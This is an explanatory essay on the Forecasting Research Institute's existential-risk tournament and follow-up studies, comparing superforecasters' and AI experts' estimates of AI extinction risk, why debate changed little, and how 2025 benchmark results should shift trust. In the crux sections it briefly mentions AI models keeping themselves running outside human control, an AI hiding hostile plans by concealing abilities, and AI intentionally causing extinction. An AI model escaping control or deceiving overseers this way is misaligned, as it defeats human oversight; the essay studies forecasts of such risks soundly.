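Some participants had a low opinion of the people they debated. One wrote that FRI seemed to have counted them as a superforecaster although they were not one, and that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A member of that group maintained that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw people rate an event as more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and recalled someone who estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. Someone else concluded that FRI had not selected superforecasters very strictly. Even McCluskey, in a note on the funding site Manifund, praised one participant as "more competent and diligent than most superforecasters" in the tournament.

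These complaints come from a few people who chose to comment, most under pseudonyms. FRI says its superforecasters had track records in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, and the person who denied being one may have misunderstood how FRI classified them. Some of the absurd answers may have come from experts.

Careless answers also have a limited effect on a median. If ten of the 88 superforecasters had typed zero without thinking, removing them would move the median up by only five places in the ranking. An average would be much more sensitive to careless answers, because the superforecasters' initial estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from 0% (possibly rounded) to 21.9%.

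The reports of low effort do more to weaken the argument from track record. The superforecasters earned their reputation by researching questions and revising their answers in response to news. If some of them rushed through dozens of estimates on a subject they found tedious or silly, their earlier scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of those estimates. The same doubt applies to the experts, who dropped out at a much higher rate.

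### Earlier estimates and the wording of the question

FRI gave participants background material for each question. On AI risk, it included seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. People's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just seen, which is known as anchoring, and one critic suspected that this was why the experts' median was near 5%. On this view, the superforecasters resisted the anchor better and also noticed that most of the estimates came from one community.

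The evidence for this is weak. The experts' first private median of 6% was close to the cluster, but many of them already knew this literature and some worked alongside the people who wrote it, so they could have given a similar number without the list. An anchor can also lower estimates as well as raise them. A participant who put the risk of AI extinction at 22% thought that others had treated 10%, the estimate in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, as the pessimists' position and had not dared to go above it. If so, the list lowered some of the experts' answers.

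Participants may also have borrowed methods as well as numbers. One recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had put their own figures into the structure of a forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the risk into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. The participant suspected that this method tends to produce answers of around 5%, because people who cannot picture a step clearly give it a probability not far from 50%. To use invented figures, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, while six at 30% each give 0.07%. Moderate-looking disagreement about each step can therefore produce a larger gap than the one between the XPT's two groups.

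The form of the question matters at least as much. When the question included the list of rare events and invited answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the public's median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Both drops are of nearly six orders of magnitude. FRI's critics disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought that percentages make people think of everyday events with chances between 5% and 95%, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another expected the list of examples to account for most of the drop.

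Professionals can struggle with small probabilities too. Karger described an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then gave a figure of about 15%.

The tournament's participants were probably much less suggestible than the public, but even a far smaller shift in their answers would be a problem. If the new format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of ten, a tiny fraction of the public's shift, the median would fall from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' present estimate. The superforecasters' figure might fall too, leaving the ratio between the groups much the same. The effect of the format therefore matters more to a regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk than to an official who only wants to know which group is more alarmed.

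### The Unjournal's evaluation

In the summer of 2024, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two anonymous assessments of FRI's report with a summary by David Reinstein and Anca Hanea. Participants and readers had already raised some of the evaluators' concerns. *Deep Analysis*, which the AI model Claude wrote for The Unjournal, compares the report with its later journal version. It lists concerns about the choice of experts, possible anchoring on the earlier forecasts, the lack of training for participants and the effect of dropouts.

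The evaluators also made newer, statistical criticisms. They objected that FRI's confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly and that FRI had not estimated how far the forecasts depended on one another. FRI had calculated the intervals by repeatedly sampling its own forecasters at random and taking the median of each sample. A narrow interval therefore means that a similar set of superforecasters would probably give a similar median, but it doesn't show whether that median is close to the truth. The method also treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not. If an official body printed "0.38%" with FRI's interval beside it, that could lead readers to mistake agreement among forecasters for knowledge of the risk.

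FRI's researchers gave no written reply to the evaluators. According to *Deep Analysis*, the 2025 journal version contains no new analysis of dropouts or of dependence between forecasts, although it states that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. The other 41 experts left early. Unless nearly all of them came from fields other than AI, the experts' 3% median includes the last forecasts of people who had dropped out.

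### Which group Karger trusts more

80,000 Hours advertised its interview with Karger as covering which group he puts the most weight on. When Rodriguez asked him which group he would have favoured before seeing the results, he did not choose. He said he had strong beliefs about these risks and that the tournament had not changed them much.

He also objected to giving each group some weight and settling on a number in between, because the truth may lie outside the range. People may be unable to tell 1% from one in a million, in which case both medians could be far too high. Others who distrust both groups give higher estimates. In the 2025 post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Michael Dickens preferred Ord's estimates to those of any forecasting platform or expert survey, and weakly endorsed a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

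Karger advises anyone who has to use the numbers to run the analysis with each group's forecast. If the conclusion stays the same, the analyst doesn't need to decide whom to trust. If it changes, the analyst should be uncertain about the conclusion and say so. His example was Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Clancy called the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophe, and found that many of his results depended on which group's forecasts he used.

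Rodriguez also asked Karger to predict which group would be more accurate on the shorter-term questions. Karger expected mixed results, perhaps with the experts ahead on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

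## Why months of argument changed so little

The tournament's participants may have failed to persuade each other because they argued too little, or because their opponents could not make the best case. FRI tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, described the study in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often with neutral moderators. Each side has to describe the other's views fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

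### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

FRI recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 above 10%. It chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

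Because FRI picked these people for their opposing views, the gap between them does not measure the usual gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In the XPT, superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates for extinction differed by a factor of eight. Here the two groups' starting medians for existential catastrophe, a somewhat broader outcome, differed by a factor of 250. The design left out AI experts with moderate views and worried superforecasters. The groups also did not divide exactly by profession, since two sceptics were experts and several of the concerned had strong public records on short-range forecasts. An official body can still use the study to understand why such people disagree.

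Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

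Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than the three had expected. One of them lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

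One sceptic began with an estimate of one in 100 million. During a call, the sceptic guessed there was a 50% chance of changing this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that anyone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now. The sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The changes did not affect the group's median, but they suggest that forecasters may choose between tiny probabilities with little thought.

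Small changes can reflect careful forecasting rather than stubbornness. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that people who revise their forecasts in small steps are more accurate than those who make large jumps. But it could only show this for questions with known outcomes, and a forecaster who barely changes an estimate about 2100 may be either careful or stubborn. FRI's participants were not unusually rigid for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. In FRI's study, 15 of the 22 participants deliberately changed their number, though most did not change it by much.

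### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, beginning with poor engagement or misunderstanding. FRI had tried hard to prevent both. The sceptics read material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, and most attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The two had to summarise each other's views.

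In a survey at the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Each side described the other's arguments largely as the other had written them. For example, the concerned correctly reported that the sceptics distrusted a case built on theory, and the sceptics that the concerned thought nobody knew how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals people intend. But the sceptics also attributed to the concerned an argument that they rarely used themselves, that people should take precautions against a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely.

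Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in the body of their report and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because FRI's own researchers judged whether the summaries matched, and a person can list an argument without seeing why anybody finds it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. Three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

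Still, the result means an official body can't simply brief superforecasters on the arguments and use their revised figure. These sceptics had about two working weeks of briefing and debate, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points, so their low estimates weren't only due to not having heard the arguments.

### What a crux is worth

The two sides might instead have disagreed because they expected different events in the next few years. If so, their estimates should converge once they know, or suppose, that a particular event has happened. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent up to ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour each on four.

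For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated what their catastrophe forecast would have to be if the answer was no. In the report's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower their risk estimate to 6.2%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 25%, so the estimate after a no must be (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) ÷ 0.8 = 29.7%.

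The average change is therefore always zero, so it cannot show how useful a question is. FRI measured how much the answer would improve the participant's forecast, on average, according to the participant's own beliefs. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the estimate after an answer, the improvement from that answer is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With base-10 logarithms, a yes in this example is worth 0.054 and a no is worth 0.0025. Since the chance of a yes is 20%, the question is worth about 0.013 on average. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the question is worth about 5% as much.

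That example is typical of the best questions FRI found. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each participant's single most valuable question had a median value of 5.3% of the oracle's among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The sceptics' percentage is higher, but they had much less uncertainty to resolve. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. A confident, consistent forecaster will therefore expect most future evidence to change their estimate very little.

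### How much the answers by 2030 could settle

Because a question can be valuable to both sides without bringing them closer together, FRI also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could keep themselves running outside human control. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

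The report works through one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Their best shared crux was a yes-or-no question. A yes would hardly move Blake but would raise Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. A no would lower Yael to 19.4% and narrow the gap to about 19. Their combined estimate of the chance of a yes is 22%, so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points after the answer. FRI's logarithmic measure gives a slightly larger reduction, of 5.35%. By both measures, the crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap, mainly because Yael would become a little less concerned if nothing alarming happened.

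The 5% applies to one question at a time. FRI did not ask what people would believe if several surprising events happened together, so the evidence that arrives by 2030 could close more of the gap than the answer to any single question. Adding up the separate effects would not give the combined effect, because many of the events would tend to occur together.

The participants also disagreed, even within their own groups, about what the events would mean. One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% if the evaluators reported these abilities, reasoning that only an AI with no hostile plans would display them openly. Others in the group would have become more worried.

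Rapid economic growth was just as ambiguous. The concerned gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one and four saw no effect. One of the concerned argued that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Another noted that the question counted only production under human control, so such growth would suggest that people had learned to control powerful systems.

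In FRI's survey after the tournament, the two groups' estimates came within a factor of three of each other once respondents assumed transformative AI by 2070. But when participants in the 2023 study assumed economic growth on that scale, their medians were 26% and 0.5%, still a factor of about 50 apart. The people with the strongest views evidently disagree about much more than whether AI will transform the economy.

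Both groups also considered many popular topics almost irrelevant to the risk. Faster American economic growth up to 2030 would not have changed either group's median forecast, and neither would a law requiring companies to test AI systems before releasing them. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. If AI did solve one, the concerned group's risk forecast would have moved only to 20%, and the sceptics' to 0.12%.

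Each group's most valuable question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would have raised their estimate to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster reached at least 5%. The concerned would have lowered theirs to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate in response to those researchers. One sceptic explained that if such people could not convince them now, a later change of mind was no reason to follow them. Participants probably meant that a change of mind by someone they trusted would be a sign of important new evidence, not that they would copy their peers. But they had already chosen which group to defer to, the same choice an official body faces, without having shown that their choice was right.

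The conditional forecasts are shaky. The concerned gave a median forecast of existential catastrophe, if AI caused a series of worsening disasters, of 37% when they had ten minutes to consider it and 17% when they had an hour. They also expected particular policies to make little difference to their views, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of how policymakers were responding to AI. An official body would be relying on similar conditional forecasts if it specified in advance which evidence would make it switch from one group's estimate to the other's.

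### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation concerns the more distant future, where FRI found the two groups much closer together. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, and very low human well-being, which FRI defined as a score below 4 out of 10 in the median country.

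| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The last row comes from a separate question about whether none of these harms would occur, which is why the sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30%. The concerned group put nearly all of the danger in this century, while the sceptics put most of it later. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

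The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but did not expect it to take over for another 350 years. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, much as the last difficult situations hold up driverless cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. Some expected AI to remain a tool, or humans and AI to merge gradually. Displacement was not necessarily a bad outcome, as some participants pointed out.

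The thousand-year agreement comes partly from the wider range of harms. Before 2100, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of 167 for existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five when low well-being and the loss of half the population are included. Even with these harms included, the difference for this century is 27 percentage points, and it shrinks to ten only over the full thousand years. FRI did not ask about extinction alone after 2100, so the two groups may still disagree about that. For this century, the concerned gave a 12% chance that a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The concerned also gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%, so the disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

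One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the emphasis on extinction misleading. They broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. An official body that asks only about extinction by 2100 would classify this reader as fairly unworried and would miss most of the danger that the sceptics expect.

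Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and a median of 20% for the eight centuries after 2200 may reflect little more than uncertainty. The answers for this century deserve more attention. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. On that view, officials can begin preparing without deciding which group to believe, but they still have to decide how quickly to act.

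### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction an extraordinary claim. The concerned were thinking of what humans have done to less capable species, and found it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

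One of the concerned described the same difference as a choice between two calculations. As an invented example, suppose three independent safeguards against human extinction each have a 30% chance of failing. If extinction requires all three to fail, its probability is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If any one failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Two people can agree on each safeguard's chance of failing and still differ by a factor of 24, because they disagree about whether extinction requires every safeguard to fail or only one.

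A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann shows that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with the same beliefs, know each other's current estimates, and know each other to be rational. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful whether people start with identical beliefs in practice. FRI's participants openly started with different beliefs and doubted each other's reasoning, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people in policy debates rarely state their starting beliefs, and that FRI wanted to make those beliefs visible.

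If starting assumptions account for most of the gap, neither knowledge of how AI systems work nor a forecasting record can show which group's assumptions are right. An official body that adopted either group's median would also be adopting that group's assumptions, and would need to defend them.

The groups also differed in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. Both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the problem would accept a theoretical solution to making AI pursue the goals people intend. Such a solution would have cut the median concerned forecast from 25% to 2% but left the median sceptic's forecast unchanged. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they worried, and pointed out that clever predictions about new technology often fail. The concerned group replied that the past offers no close precedent,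 so forecasters have to rely more on theory.

Researchers could partly test who is right by checking how multi-step arguments about earlier technologies turned out. Rosenberg and colleagues propose studying whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse. A poor record for these arguments would favour the superforecasters. But waiting for a demonstration is safe only if the first serious one does limited damage, and the two sides also disagree about that.

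### Whether people look for evidence that they are right

Karger and colleagues give a less flattering explanation in their 2025 paper on the tournament. They argue that participants' failure to persuade one another would be puzzling if they had been weighing evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk an embarrassing score. People forecasting for 2100 face little of that risk because they will probably never find out if they were wrong, and they can meanwhile enjoy believing they are right.

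The paper's main evidence for this explanation is that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern also has a simpler explanation, because anyone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable future systems should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the end of the century. The paper's other evidence is that these participants overestimated how worried everybody else was, but misjudging other people's views does not show that they misjudged AI.

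The explanation would also apply to the sceptics, who were just as unlikely to be proved wrong soon. It weakens the best argument for deferring to superforecasters, because they earned their record on questions that would soon expose a mistake. If the pressure of being checked kept them accurate, their record is weaker evidence of how well they forecast without it. The explanation also weakens the case for the experts, most of whom had never forecast under that pressure. An official body that accepted it would have reason to trust both groups' forecasts for 2100 less than their forecasts for next year, but no reason to prefer either group.

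FRI's crux questions can help tell these explanations apart. In 2023 the participants recorded how much each answer should change their estimates. Those who merely started from different assumptions should change their estimates by about that much once the answers are known, while those protecting a favourite view will find reasons not to.

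## 2025: the first forecasts are scored

Most of those crux questions concern events up to 2030. The 2022 tournament had also asked about nearer dates, and FRI published its first scores in September 2025. By mid-2025, FRI had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

### Four results in AI

Three of the AI questions asked how well the best system would score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine; and QuALITY, which tests whether a system has understood passages several thousand words long. Another question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the hardest mathematics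 contest for school students. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, the research group Epoch AI noted that no AI system had yet scored high enough for gold, but AI systems reached that score in July.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
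| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI. Their probabilities for the four results add up to about one expected result for the experts and less than half of one for the superforecasters. The headline of Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) added that the forecasters "were all wrong". That is a harsh judgment of the experts' 43.5% forecast for QuALITY, since events with that probability happen almost half the time. It also leaves out that the experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

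An earlier contest produced the opposite ranking. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional superforecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), their forecasts were too low, as were forecasters' predictions in his follow-up contest for 2023, but experts underestimated progress by even more. The rankings may differ because different kinds of experts took part. FRI recruited partly through circles where people already expected AI to advance quickly, and a wider sample of machine learning researchers might not have beaten the superforecasters. An official body that cites the 2025 result in favour of "the experts" should therefore check that it is consulting the same kind of expert.

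Forecasters will not necessarily keep underestimating AI. In a later survey about progress during 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%). It was too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Those forecasters had seen several more years of rapid progress than the XPT's participants, so their better results are little evidence of who was right to be surprised in 2022.

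### All 38 questions together

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity as $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

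The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' knowledge may explain their result, but so may a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from the technology they study. The climate and AI specialists were different people, and two fields are too few to tell these explanations apart.

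Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than the educated members of the public whom FRI used for comparison, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile on the same curve.

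Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such rules don't help estimate extinction risk, because a no-change rule would put the probability at zero and score perfectly every year until extinction happened.

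Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest accuracy gap between the groups. Weak evidence suggests that the median was also more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was not more accurate than trend extrapolation. An official body would therefore have gained far more accuracy by consulting many people from either group than by picking the right group and asking one of its members. Whether to combine the groups is a separate problem, because their median estimates of extinction risk are so far apart.

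### Accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction

FRI had hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose long-run estimates to believe. It divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate forecasters on the short-run questions were not clearly more or less worried about AI risk than the others, but this was a weak test. Participants answered only some of those questions, so each person's score rests on few outcomes and depends heavily on luck, which would hide a modest correlation between accuracy and concern. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run,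 so short-run scores could hardly distinguish them from the sceptics.

### How far four surprises should move an official body

The AI results do separate the groups, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose an official body regards the two groups as rival sources on AI progress and starts with equal trust in each, or odds of 1 to 1. After an event occurs, it multiplies the odds in the experts' favor by the ratio of the probability the experts gave the event to the probability the superforecasters gave it.

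If the four AI results were independent of each other, the body could multiply the four ratios:

(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65.

Odds of 65 to 1 would put more than 98% of the body's trust in the experts, which would nearly settle the matter.

If the four results instead reflect one surprise, that AI progressed faster than people expected, the body should count it once. The average probabilities then give odds of 24.6 ÷ 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1, so the experts get 72% of the trust and the superforecasters 28%.

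The single surprise is the much more plausible reading. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are all written tests, and developers improved scores on all three by building better large language models. If the results were independent, someone who learned in 2023 that AI had done far better than expected on MATH would have had no reason to raise their forecast for MMLU, and hardly any forecaster would accept that. The mistakes also had a common cause, since a superforecaster who doubted that deep learning would get much further would have been too low on all four questions.

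The figure of 2.5 is rough because an average represents a shared cause only crudely. Suppose the other three outcomes always occur if an AI wins IMO gold. The probability of all four is then the probability of IMO gold, and the odds become 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or 3.7 to 1, which gives the experts 79%. The true dependence is probably somewhat looser, which would push the odds higher, but not close to 65. But the 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, and the groups' equal overall record is a reason not to give too much weight to the experts' best subject. A moderate preference for the experts on the speed of AI progress seems about right.

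### Why this says less about extinction

Someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong that it will kill everyone. The benchmarks, such as winning a gold medal in mathematics, test only the beginning of what extinction would require. An AI would also have to acquire much broader abilities and the means to act in the world, its developers would have to fail to control it, and governments would have to fail to stop it.

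FRI's survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much of the gap faster progress could explain. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and AI experts gave 20%. Multiplying these by each group's median estimate of extinction risk by 2100, assuming AGI (1% and 6%), gives roughly 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts. If the superforecasters accepted the experts' chance of AGI, their result would rise only to 0.2%. Even if both groups became certain of AGI by 2070, their results would still differ by a factor of six.

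The survey leaves more room for agreement on transformative AI, which FRI defined by economic growth. The superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the AI experts 15%, so accepting the experts' view would roughly quadruple this part of the superforecasters' estimate. But the experts' answers about growth are unreliable. Karger quoted the AI experts as giving a 25% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, but Hadshar shows that this figure came from five people. In the later survey, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The same 23 gave 15% for such growth by 2070, which contradicts their 5% by 2100.

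The benchmark results therefore give superforecasters a good reason to raise their estimates of AI's abilities, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. An official body can't apply the 72% to the extinction figures without assuming that people who judge the pace of AI correctly are also better at judging how humanity would cope with it. None of the 38 questions tested that assumption, though it may be true.

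### An unequal test

A defender of the superforecasters could object that the comparison favours the experts. Evidence of fast progress can appear within three years, but a forecast that extinction is very unlikely cannot be confirmed before 2100. On this view, the experts were bound to look better at first, even if the superforecasters are correct about the risk.

The tournament's numbers support this. Hadshar gives the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. If no catastrophe happens by then, the same calculation favours the superforecasters by 99.99 ÷ 99.65, or 1.003 to 1. If none happens by 2100, it favours them by only 1.11 to 1. An official body that gave the experts 72% of the weight in 2025, and updated only on 75 years without a catastrophe, would still give them about 70% in 2100.

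This is partly because the groups disagree little about survival. Both expected it, so survival is only weak evidence in favour of either group. They disagreed more about AI progress, and the superforecasters could have gained from those questions too. If AI had stalled and none of the four results had occurred, the shared-surprise calculation would have favoured them by 90.3 ÷ 75.4, or 1.2 to 1. They stood to gain less than the experts because both groups mostly expected a stall.

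This answers the charge that the scoring was unfair, but the objection still limits what the scores can show. If an official body raised its extinction estimate towards the experts' after every impressive benchmark result, but didn't lower it comparably after each year without serious harm from AI, the estimate would drift upwards whether or not the danger was real. To avoid this, the body could keep separate records for forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of the harm it causes. Sceptics can earn credit for their forecasts of harm well before 2100 if events that the worried group considered fairly likely keep failing to occur.

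### What 2030 will settle

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. The most striking is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea that AI might escape human control, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1. Otherwise it would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1.

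The 9% is weakly supported, though. Hadshar reports that it comes from five AI experts, whose estimates moved further apart during the tournament, while the superforecasters' moved closer together. Among experts of all kinds the median was 3%, and with that figure a yes would favor the experts by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A yes would also partly repeat the surprise of 2025, so multiplying the 9 by the earlier 2.5 would overstate the evidence.

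The outcome also depends on what Bostrom says about AGI. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reported that in September 2025 he thought the world was "on the track towards" AGI. A year later, *ఏఐ ఇప్పటికే మనుషుల్లా ఆలోచిస్తోంది* (Andhrajyothy, 2026), a Telugu-language newspaper article, reported him as saying that some AI agents show signs of self-awareness and give better answers on moral philosophy than many philosophers. It did not report him as declaring that AGI exists.

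Other people have already said that AGI is here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so in March 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, pointed out that nobody agrees on what the term means. Huang repeated the claim in September after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said he thought AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Bostrom could call the same systems AGI tomorrow, or decline to for years, without any change in what AI can do.

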